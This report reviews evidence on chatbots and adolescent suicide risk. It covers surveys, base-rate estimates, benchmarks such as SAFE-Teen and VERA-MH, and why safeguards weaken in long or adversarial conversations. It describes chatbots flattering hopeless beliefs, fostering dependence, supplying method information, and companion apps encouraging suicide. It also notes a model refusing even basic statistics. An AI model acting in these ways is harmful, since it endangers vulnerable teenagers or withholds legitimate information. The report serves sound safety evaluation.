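Clinicians have begun to publish cases in which psychotic symptoms appeared or worsened during heavy AI use. A review of these cases suggested that the chatbot might trigger new symptoms, amplify early ones, help build up a delusion over many conversations, or become its subject. For suicide, the closest public equivalent to these case reports is court files. Published cases and lawsuits are useful for working out how harm could happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

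One study of 35,000 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, found replies that were manipulative or abusive and some that treated self-harm as normal. Chat logs like these also don't show what happened to the users.

In the 2026 RAND survey, 25.0% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice found it very helpful and 66.7% found it somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect flattery rather than good advice. A teenager who feels hopeless might well be grateful for a reply that agreed with them. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died. Its question was about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so most of the satisfied users were probably never suicidal.

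Nagata and colleagues cite no study that measures whether using a chatbot changes adolescents' risk of attempting suicide or dying by it. They conclude that current evidence does not suggest that chatbot use directly causes suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This conclusion offers little reassurance, because few studies could have detected an effect.

### How many deaths would there be if chatbots had no effect?

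It is possible to estimate how many teenage chatbot users would die by suicide anyway. KFF's analysis counted 1,478 adolescent deaths by suicide in the United States in 2024. In the question-by-question results, Pew Research Center (2025) gives the share of teenagers who use a chatbot several times a week or more as 46%. If chatbots had no effect, and the teenagers who died used them as much as others did, the number of deaths among these frequent users would be:

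1,478 × 0.46 ≈ 680 a year

That is about 13 a week. Pew did not offer "once a week" as an answer, so the figure for all weekly users would be slightly higher. For all teenagers who ever use a chatbot, it would be about 950.

If these teenagers sought emotional support from chatbots at the 12% rate Pew found, about 180 a year would have done so. If suicidal teenagers are twice as likely as other teenagers to seek it, as in the example of the 1,000 teenagers, the number is about 325. So even if chatbots made no difference, parents in roughly 180 to 325 families a year could find intimate conversations with a chatbot on a dead child's phone.

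The calculation is good enough to show the scale, but it combines deaths from 2024 with usage from late 2025, when chatbots were probably more popular. The age bands also may not match exactly.

Only a large effect would be noticeable in these national totals. If frequent use raised a teenager's risk of suicide by 10%, there would be about 68 more deaths a year. The total fell by 77 between 2023 and 2024, so an increase of 68 could easily be lost in ordinary year-to-year variation. A 10% reduction in risk would be just as hard to see. A doubling of the risk would add 680 deaths a year, which would be hard to miss. The falling numbers are therefore some evidence against a very large harmful effect, at least up to 2024, but they are consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

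### How a chatbot could make things worse

Researchers worry most that a general-purpose chatbot will do harm by agreeing with a teenager. Depressed teenagers often believe things that are untrue or exaggerated, such as that nobody cares or that nothing will improve. A good friend would dispute these beliefs, but a chatbot that has learned to please may accept them and build on them. Over many conversations, the teenager then hears their own hopelessness repeated in a calm and well-informed voice. The experiments on sycophancy found that agreement makes people surer of themselves, but they studied quarrels, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to despair. In tests with a fictional depressed teenager who planned to cut off contact with people, companion chatbots mostly went along with the plan, which at least shows that chatbots can agree in this way.

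The second worry is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die when they feel both that they belong nowhere and that they are a burden on others. They are more likely to act on that wish if they have also lost some of their fear of death and pain. A chatbot could strengthen a teenager's feeling of not belonging by standing in for friends, and the feeling of being a burden by making them less inclined to ask anyone for help. Repeated talk about self-harm could reduce their fear of death and pain. Theorists have proposed these effects, but few studies have tested them yet.

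The typical teenager who uses AI companions shows little sign of withdrawing from friends. Robb and Mann found that 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent less. But 6% of a large group is still many people, and lonely teenagers are more likely to be among them. One in three companion users had also chosen at least once to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person.

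That choice can delay help. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media with psychiatrists at Stanford, argues that a chatbot's warm tone can leave a teenager feeling looked after while nobody who could help knows about the problem. Chatbots also tend to end their replies with another question, which keeps the conversation going when the teenager should be turning to a parent or counsellor. The assessment examined replies and did not follow real teenagers, so the delay is plausible but unmeasured. RAND's finding that 63.3% had told nobody is consistent with such a delay, but equally consistent with teenagers having a bad day, getting some advice and seeing nothing worth reporting.

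Part of this depends on design, which companies can change. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated chats, failures linked to emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15% when the model was told that the user was a teenager and that it should avoid fostering dependence.

Last, a chatbot may give a suicidal teenager information that makes an attempt more dangerous, as the Raine family alleges ChatGPT did. The same information may exist elsewhere online, but a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and tailor its answers. Of all the routes, this one depends least on psychological theory. Suicidal crises often pass, so a more lethal attempt can kill someone who would otherwise have survived the crisis. It is unknown how often chatbots provide such information outside of tests.

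### How a chatbot could help

McBain and colleagues noted in 2025 that 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode had received no mental health care in the past year. Without a chatbot, these teenagers might have nobody to turn to.

A chatbot may get a teenager to talk about suicide when they otherwise wouldn't. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, an analysis of chatbot replies, cites research showing that talking to young people about suicide does not increase the risk of an attempt, although people often fear that raising the subject will put the idea into someone's head. Adolescents with suicidal thoughts often welcome the conversation, but stigma holds them back, and a chatbot lowers that barrier. Robb and Mann found that 14% of AI companion users liked that AI doesn't judge them, and 12% liked that they could tell it things they wouldn't tell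 friends or family.

However, the research on talking about suicide is about conversations with people. A person who hears that a teenager is suicidal can stay with them, call someone or check on them the next day. Telling a chatbot could be very valuable if it helps a teenager prepare to tell a parent, but it could do harm if it brings just enough relief that they never tell anyone. We can't tell from the surveys which of these is happening.

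Referral is easier to measure. Of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% recalled a chatbot telling them where they could get mental health support. Among those who felt lonely sometimes or often, 48% did. The 39% figure is not necessarily a poor result, because children with everyday problems, such as a complaint about a teacher, did not need a referral. The survey did not cover the important question of whether any of the children who were referred sought that support.

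Chatbots also offer company at night, when friends are asleep and a school counsellor's office is closed. In Robb and Mann's survey, 17% of companion users valued having something to talk to at any hour. A late-night conversation could help a teenager get through to the morning, or it could keep them awake and brooding. Nagata and colleagues want researchers to record use automatically, so that they can compare how teenagers feel after chatting at bedtime, at weekends and during school hours.

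## How do chatbots answer teenagers who show signs of suicide risk?

Researchers try to learn how chatbots usually reply when a teenager hints at suicide, which surveys and lawsuits cannot show. They send chatbots the kinds of messages a person at risk might write, then score the replies. Early tests used single questions, while newer multi-turn tests score a whole conversation and have found a weakness that the single questions missed.

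### Single questions about suicide

In August 2025, Ryan McBain and other researchers at RAND published a test of how three chatbots answer 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted the questions into five levels, from very low to very high, by the risk that someone might use the answer to attempt suicide. Requests for national statistics came near the bottom and requests for instructions at the top. The researchers put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini (a ChatGPT model), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected 9,000 replies.

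All three chatbots declined every very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk one. For questions between these extremes, their answers bore little relation to the clinicians' ratings. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time and to low-risk questions 73% of the time. ChatGPT and Claude both tended to answer questions about how lethal different methods are. Gemini was too cautious and declined even to give basic statistics. The study came out on the day the Raines sued OpenAI, and McBain told 404 Media that Adam's experiences were consistent with the problems it raised.

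Other researchers have found similar errors when chatbots rate a person's risk. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which three chatbots underrated the most urgent cases among military veterans and overrated the least urgent. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended hospital care for every veteran.

The models in the RAND study are now old. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with the same 30 questions. It also tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. An answer counted as direct if it supplied the information requested, and as indirect if it acknowledged the question but turned to the user's safety, feelings or sources of help. The table shows the share of direct answers.

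| Risk level of the question | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 52.5% | 35.8% | 63.0% | 5.3% |
| Low | 89–93% | 64.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 12.8% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 0% |

OpenAI's models still answered many high-risk questions. But that level has only five questions, so always answering one more raises a model's response rate by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.1's 14% at the very high level comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered 81% of the time.

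Ash gave the fewest direct answers, but Stamatis and colleagues caution that directness is not a measure of safety. Ash avoided about 95% of the very-low-risk questions, so a student who wanted a statistic for an essay would usually have got a reply about something else. The chatbots also received each question without any earlier conversation that might show who was asking and why.

Newer models do very well on some other tests of this kind. Stamatis and colleagues ran one test with plainly unsafe requests and another in which a user tries over several messages to get around a refusal. Every current model they tested responded safely in nearly every run. A set of prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, was harder. On the suicide and self-harm prompts, 0.4% of replies from Ash, 8.2% from Gemini 3 Flash and 44% from GPT-5.1 contained potentially harmful content.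 A near-perfect score on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond safely to a different set.

### Conversations with simulated teenagers

A teenager may hint at suicidal thoughts, deny them when asked, or refuse help. Mock and colleagues at Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI built SAFE-Teen to test how chatbots respond in these situations, and published the results in November 2026. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each scenario describes the teenager's history, the people who could help, and what a safe reply should include. Some are about suicide and self-harm, while others involve abuse, eating disorders, requests for a diagnosis, or attachment to the chatbot. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager in short, casual messages for up to 20 exchanges.

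The researchers copied these conversations at set points and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. When the chatbot asked about something the teenager had held back, the teenager answered plainly in one copy and, in the others, told part of it, hinted at it or denied it. When the chatbot suggested outside help, the teenager accepted or declined. When it refused a request, the teenager accepted the refusal, rephrased the request or argued. This produced 983 versions of the 106 scenarios.

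They ran the versions on 18 models, with and without a system prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and instructing the model to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid fostering dependence. This produced 32,555 conversations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the conversations against 22 criteria, 14 of which concern urgent dangers. For example, a chatbot should check for immediate danger when a teenager expresses suicidal thoughts, and should never help plan or hide an attempt.

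The models failed 43.3% of the time without the prompt and 24.9% with it. This count is strict, because failing a criterion in any version of a scenario counted as failing it for the whole scenario. The failure rate was lower for single conversations. For example, without the prompt, the models failed 19.9% of the time in conversations where the teenager accepted outside help.

For the urgent dangers alone, the combined rate across all 18 models fell from 37.1% to 24.5%. The table compares some of the better-known models on these criteria.

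| Model | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 23.0% | 18.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning (Meta) | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 52.6% | 30.2% |

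The choice of model can matter more than the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol did better when it wasn't told the user's age than Gemini 4 Argon did when it was told.

When a teenager showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the models failed to respond to those signs in 52% of cases, with or without the prompt. They also failed to respond to self-harm in close to 75% of cases, and the prompt hardly changed that. Under the criteria, a chatbot should ask about injuries and suicidal intent after a recent episode of self-harm.

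The scoring explains part of this difference. On emotional dependence, where failures fell sharply, a reply can earn a partial mark, and many replies improved only from a failure to a partial mark. Fully satisfactory replies rose from about 4% to 18%. Indirect suicide risk is scored as pass or fail, so a partly improved reply would still count as a failure.

The wording of the prompt probably matters more. Much of it forbids particular behaviour, such as romantic role-play, which a model can avoid in any conversation. The prompt also tells the model to refer a teenager in immediate danger to crisis support, but this only helps if the model recognises the danger.

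Common Sense Media found the same gap in its 2025 risk assessments. According to a summary by Mock and colleagues, chatbots offered crisis resources when a teenager stated their distress openly, but could not handle warning signs spread over several messages.

### Noticing a risk and acting on it

Chatbots' reasoning usually mentions a teenager's warning signs, even when it doesn't treat them as a safety concern. Nine of the chatbots that Mock and colleagues studied save the reasoning text they generate before a reply, and the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read it. Of the details that clinicians had flagged, the reasoning in the opening exchange treated 69% as a safety concern, mentioned 30% without connecting them to any danger, and left out 1%. Once the teenager had disclosed a detail in full, the share treated as a concern rose to 89%.

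The researchers then compared the reasoning with the replies that followed. The share of replies that failed was:

- 66% when the reasoning did not notice the risk
- 58% when it noticed the risk but did not plan every step the criterion required
- 14% when it noticed the risk and planned every required step

Identifying a risk helped little unless the model's reasoning also included a plan to respond, such as asking about suicidal thoughts or suggesting a trusted adult. In 6% of cases, the reasoning identified the risk but called for skipping or delaying a required step, and 68% of those replies failed. The step was almost always skipped or delayed because the teenager had already refused help. A teenager who is ashamed or afraid of their parents' reaction may well refuse the first offer, and if the chatbot then gives up, they are left to handle the problem alone.

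These comparisons do not prove that better planning causes better replies. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, and saved reasoning can leave out some of what shaped a reply. Still, the gap between 58% and 14% is large, and it suggests that developers could test telling the model which steps to take when a user shows a sign of risk, instead of only telling it to be careful.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots in a crisis

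*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two companion apps, a category SAFE-Teen did not include, with four general-purpose chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. The team tested the public version of each product. On Character.AI, they tested three characters: a friend, a therapist and a bully.

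A language model simulated six people in crisis, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. It simulated each person at an ideation stage, when they had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and at a planning stage, when they had a plan. The researchers collected ten 20-turn conversations for each combination, for a total of 960.

The judge, GPT-5.4, marked the chatbots' replies for nine harmful behaviours, including glorifying suicide, agreeing with hopeless beliefs, shaming the user, and taking the place of professional care. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation with five or more marks as high-intensity harm.

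| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same underlying model and scored within eight points of one another. The friend did about as badly as the bully, so a cruel character is not the main problem.

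The companion apps became more dangerous as the crisis deepened. With the 13-year-old girl, they averaged 9.5 harmful marks per conversation at the ideation stage and 16.0 at the planning stage, while the general-purpose chatbots averaged 6.2 at both. With the 17-year-old boy, the average rose from 11.6 to 18.3 for the companion apps and from 3.0 to 5.1 for the general-purpose chatbots.

Across all six people, 170 of the 240 companion conversations at the planning stage contained suicide encouragement, meaning at least one reply that glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave information about a method. The marks against GPT-5.5 were for milder harms, and at the ideation stage most were for taking the place of human company.

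As in SAFE-Teen, chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply well. Grok 4.3 recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations reached the high-intensity level. The companion apps often listened without judging, but at the ideation stage they pointed the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

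Liao and colleagues tested the public products, so the companies' own safeguards could intervene. In one conversation, a Character.AI filter did not interrupt until the 18th turn, long after the user had begun to describe a plan, and the conversation then resumed. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the failures came from training, system prompts or product design.

### What each test counts as a failure

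A chatbot can supply something dangerous, miss a warning sign, or answer so coldly that the teenager stops talking. A test that looks for one of these faults may miss the others. In the rerun of the RAND questions, Gemini 3 Flash never gave a direct answer to a high-risk question, while GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. In SAFE-Teen, however, Google's newer models failed about half of the urgent-danger criteria without the prompt, and OpenAI's newer models failed far fewer. The two tests used different model versions, so the comparison is rough, but a chatbot's reluctance to answer questions about suicide is clearly a poor guide to how it treats a suicidal teenager.

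VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, scores these faults separately. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, explain how it works. A language model plays 100 different users, 90 of them at low, medium or high risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. A judge model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, covering five dimensions:

- whether the chatbot detects possible risk
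- whether it confirms the risk by asking
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether it is supportive
- whether it respects the limits of what an AI should do

The judge separates replies with a high potential for harm from merely suboptimal ones on each dimension. Shaming the user or failing to give crisis resources counts as potentially harmful. Sounding robotic, repeating itself, or flagging a risk where there is none makes a reply suboptimal.

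Chatbots appear to omit needed safety steps much more often than they give dangerous advice. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) applied an early version of VERA-MH to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to the judge, the chatbot did not check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe in 45 of the conversations. In 21, it did not properly guide the user towards mental health care and a trusted person, and in two it shared information about possible suicide methods. A test that looked only for dangerous content would have passed most of these conversations.

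The table sets out what each test measures.

| Test | Who writes the user's messages | What the researchers tested | What counts against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND questions, as rerun by Stamatis and colleagues | Researchers, one question at a time | The model alone | No pass mark; the test measures how often the answer is direct |
| SAFE-Teen (Mock and colleagues) | A model playing teenagers | The model alone | Failing any of 22 criteria, including failing to ask or to refer |
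| Crisis-stage test (Liao and colleagues) | A model playing people aged 13 to 68 | The public product | Any of nine harmful behaviours |
| VERA-MH (Belli and colleagues) | A model playing people of various ages | The model alone | Harm or omission on five dimensions, with a milder mark for coldness and false alarms |

A hard stop would do well on the RAND questions because it would never give a dangerous answer. But it could lose marks for its tone in VERA-MH, and it would fail in SAFE-Teen wherever the teenager needed a follow-up question. A company that tuned its chatbot to one of these tests could easily make it worse on another.

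### How far to trust simulated teenagers and automated judges

No teenagers took part in SAFE-Teen or checked its simulated messages. Clinicians compared candidate models for the teenager's role and rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. Clinicians know how teenagers talk in a clinic, but teenagers may write differently to a chatbot.

The simulated users in VERA-MH were less convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication at a median of 3 out of 5, and some found them repetitive. The designers also set how openly each simulated user would disclose suicidal thoughts, but the ratings of clinicians who read the conversations matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. People who disclose little are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so if the simulation does not portray them reliably, the test may be a poor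 measure of how a chatbot handles the cases where it is most likely to fail.

Automated judges are the other weak point. Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Three clinicians rated each conversation, with an agreement of 0.77. The main judge model, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. These are good figures for such a subjective task. However, when most of the clinicians rated a chatbot's behavior as potentially harmful, the four judge models tested caught it only 77% to 85% of the time. A chatbot could therefore look safer in VERA-MH than it would to clinicians.

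Mock and colleagues had less evidence that their judge was accurate. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the judge matched their majority on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all. The judge and the majority both rated how well the chatbot had replied in only 58 decisions, and their agreement on those was 0.66. In the crisis-stage test, six experts approved most of the rubric's definitions, but their approval doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly.

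A judge might also favour models from its own company, so Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model family grade itself. The two largest comparisons show no obvious sign of this bias. The Claude judge in SAFE-Teen gave an OpenAI model the lowest failure rate without the prompt, and the OpenAI judge in the crisis-stage test found the least harm in Claude.

Some of the disagreement comes from the clinicians, who differed with one another about 25% of the time in the VERA-MH study. Most commonly, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. The clinicians in SAFE-Teen found it hard to agree on when a chatbot should ask about risk and when asking would introduce a worry the teenager did not have. The 52% failure rate on indirect risk depends on the rule they chose. A rule that favours asking seems reasonable, since research suggests that asking young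 people about suicide does not increase their risk, but another panel might have chosen a different rule.

SAFE-Teen and VERA-MH also tested models without the banners, classifiers and parental alerts of a consumer app. Teenagers who use the finished app may be better protected than the failure rates suggest. That protection will vary by company, and the crisis-stage test shows that some finished products do very badly. The failure rates could also be too low, because the simulated conversations are short. SAFE-Teen stops after 20 exchanges, and safeguards can weaken over longer conversations.

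### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues avoided the problem of simulated users by sampling 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Ash can give a helpline number, and a separate classifier can trigger a banner with crisis resources.

A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI). Psychologists reviewed the conversations that it flagged and the classifier had missed, and they confirmed 80 cases. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved NSSI and counted as failures.

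Stamatis and colleagues report this as 3 failures in the 800 conversations the judge flagged, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury in 264 of those conversations. Excluding them raises the rate to at least 0.56%, which is still low.

The judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or NSSI, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that Ash failed in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved suicidal thoughts or NSSI, so a failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations would mean that Ash failed in half of the conversations where crisis resources were needed. By the usual statistical standard, six successes out of six are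 compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A much larger random sample is needed to narrow this range.

The study also counts only whether the user received crisis resources, so a conversation with a helpline number passes even if the rest of the reply was poor. After one of the three conversations that failed, the user wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. The user had received crisis resources a week before that conversation and got them again three days after it.

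The transcripts show that real users can be indirect in ways few test designers would have thought of. One user had set up a private code for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot recognized the meaning from the earlier conversation and gave crisis resources.

However, Ash's makers trained it on psychotherapy data, and its users chose a mental health chatbot and agreed to take part in research. A 14-year-old who hints at suicide while asking a general-purpose chatbot for homework help may write differently and get a different answer.

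## Why do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). For example, ChatGPT may give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

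The text from which the model computes each reply changes during a conversation, though the model does not. At the start, the company's instructions make up most of that text. After several hundred messages, they are a small part of it, and nearly everything else is what the user and the chatbot have written.

### How a conversation drifts

Language models learn from writing in which a speaker usually keeps the same tone and opinions throughout, so they tend to continue a conversation the way it has gone so far. If a chatbot has agreed for fifty messages that nobody cares about the user, a reply that disputes this would break from the pattern.

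In December 2025, Anthropic described a test of this pull towards consistency. Newer Claude models picked up partway through real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, which users had shared through a feedback button. Older models had written the earlier replies and had sometimes handled the subject badly. The newer model treats those replies as its own, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, and the later Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the time. The pull is evidently strong, but better training can overcome much of it.

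Sycophancy adds to the problem. A user who feels hopeless may make the same claim in twenty different ways, and a chatbot that has learned to please users has to avoid agreeing every time. Anthropic ran a similar takeover test for sycophancy, with much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations with bad replies for this test, so some may have needed little correction, but it acknowledged that all three models had a lot of room to improve.

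Anthropic attributes the differences between its models to a trade-off between warmth and willingness to disagree. It emphasised disagreeing with users when training Haiku 4.5, but this could feel excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The change may suit most users, but it serves someone in despair less well, because they may need the chatbot to disagree.

Risk can also be spread over many messages that look harmless one by one. A teenager might mention sleeping badly, then an hour later feeling like a burden, then giving away a favourite guitar. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested whether chatbots put such signs together. They wrote eight conversations in which a user's suicide risk rises over five messages, and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese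 company ByteDance. The chatbots directed the user to suitable help in time in:

- 42% of cases when each message arrived alone in a new chat
- 50% when the messages arrived one after another in an ordinary conversation
- 88% when one prompt gathered all the messages so far and told the chatbot to consider them together

The ordinary conversations contained the same disclosures as the gathered prompts, but the chatbots did little better in them than when they saw each message alone, so having the evidence in the conversation was often not enough. These conversations were very short, so the problem can begin long before a chat has run for hours.

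The study is small, with 24 cases for each format. The gap was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT. The gathered prompts also left out the chatbot's own replies and included an explicit instruction to use all the information, so Liu and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

*It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint article from King's College London, argues that a user can get worse over days or weeks through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when none of the chatbot's replies is overtly unsafe.

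Starting a new chat removes the earlier evidence of risk. Unless the company carries information over between chats, a user who described a suicide plan last night and opens a new chat this morning looks like any other user. The new chat also clears the agreement that built up in the earlier one, so the chatbot may respond better to an explicit statement of risk, but the user may not repeat that statement.

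### How small error rates add up

A long conversation would be more dangerous even if the chatbot's replies never got worse, because it contains more chances to fail. Suppose that a conversation has 20 turns where a bad reply could do harm. The chatbot handles each one correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake on one turn has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one failure is then:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

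If a conversation has 20 risky turns and errors are independent, a chatbot that handles each one correctly 95% of the time would fail at least once in about 64% of such conversations. This failure rate would fall to 18% at 99% accuracy per turn and 2% at 99.9%. Keeping it below 5% would require about 99.75% accuracy per turn.

An error rate of 5% is realistic for at least one related task. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot a single message describing a psychiatric problem and asked how soon the person needed care. In 5.5% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, though the true rate could plausibly be from 1.8% to 15.9%. The messages were several hundred words long and contained every relevant fact, far more than a teenager usually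 gives a chatbot at once.

The heaviest users have many more than 20 risky turns. By his family's count, Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times. Even if a chatbot had a 99% chance of responding correctly to each mention, independent of the others, it would have an 88% chance of failing at least once.

Real mistakes are not independent, though. A chatbot that fails on every risky turn in 5% of conversations and never fails in the rest also has a 95% success rate per turn, but only 5% of its conversations contain a failure, not 64%. A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies probably causes some clustering, since a bad reply becomes part of the text the next one is based on. The share of conversations with a failure is therefore probably lower than the simple calculation suggests, but those conversations may contain repeated failures.

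Safeguards can also be weakest early in a conversation, and a test that reports one score for the whole exchange can miss this. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, had an automated judge score three OpenAI models after every turn of scripted ten-turn conversations. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Adam used it, averaged 8.4 out of 10 for detecting a crisis. But in a scenario about a minor who self-harms, it scored 3.6 in the early turns, when the user was first disclosing the problem. The newer GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in that scenario.

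### Models and clinicians compared

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get worse at spotting suicidal thoughts as a conversation gets longer. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance so that they could not quietly change it to suit the results.

The researchers inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Clinicians had checked the statements, which were placed at different depths, up to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether suicidal ideation was present. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when there are few missed cases (high sensitivity) and few of the flags are false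 alarms (high precision).

F1 fell as conversations got longer in every family of models. Larger and newer models did better, but they declined too. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models, which companies sell access to but do not release for download, still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The best models started with very high scores, so a model can decline over a long conversation and still do this task better than a person.

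Kalinich and colleagues tested 12 of the top models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. Changes in the models' scores depended on the content and direction of the earlier conversation, and length alone did not explain them. The largest drop came after adversarial text, which is designed to wear down a model's safeguards. A suicidal teenager who argues with every offer of help may push a chatbot in a similar direction without trying to. This evidence suggests that companies should worry more about a conversation that has steadily become more hopeless than about a much longer one on a harmless subject such as algebra.

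Repeating the instructions typically recovered 89% of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the adversarial ones. This fits the idea that instructions lose influence as other text accumulates. It also suggests that companies could easily reduce the problem, though not eliminate it, by having their software insert a hidden reminder before each reply.

The models in this study had a single task and explicit instructions to do it. A chatbot helping with an essay has to detect a suicidal remark without being told to look for one, and then write a good reply. SAFE-Teen found that a model can detect a risk and still respond badly.

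### The companies' own scores

Anthropic's December 2025 results show a large gap between single messages and conversations. The table gives the share of appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic tested Claude without its usual system prompt.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Conversations taken over midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
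| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The older Opus 4.1 does almost as well as Opus 4.5 on single messages but much worse in conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have seen little reason to improve it.

The gap could appear even if Opus 4.5 does not deteriorate as a conversation continues. With a success rate of 98.6% per turn, only about 86% of conversations would still be flawless after 11 risky turns. The multi-turn test is also stricter, because it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, as well as whether it avoids harmful content. The 91% score does not show that taking over a troubled conversation is easier than starting a new one, because Anthropic used different conversations for the two tests.

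Anthropic published newer figures in September 2026 in the system card (the testing and safety report) issued with Claude Fable 5.1. The next table gives the results for suicide and self-harm, with margins of error for the conversations. The last column shows how each model did with the system prompt Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its consumer site.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai prompt |
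|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

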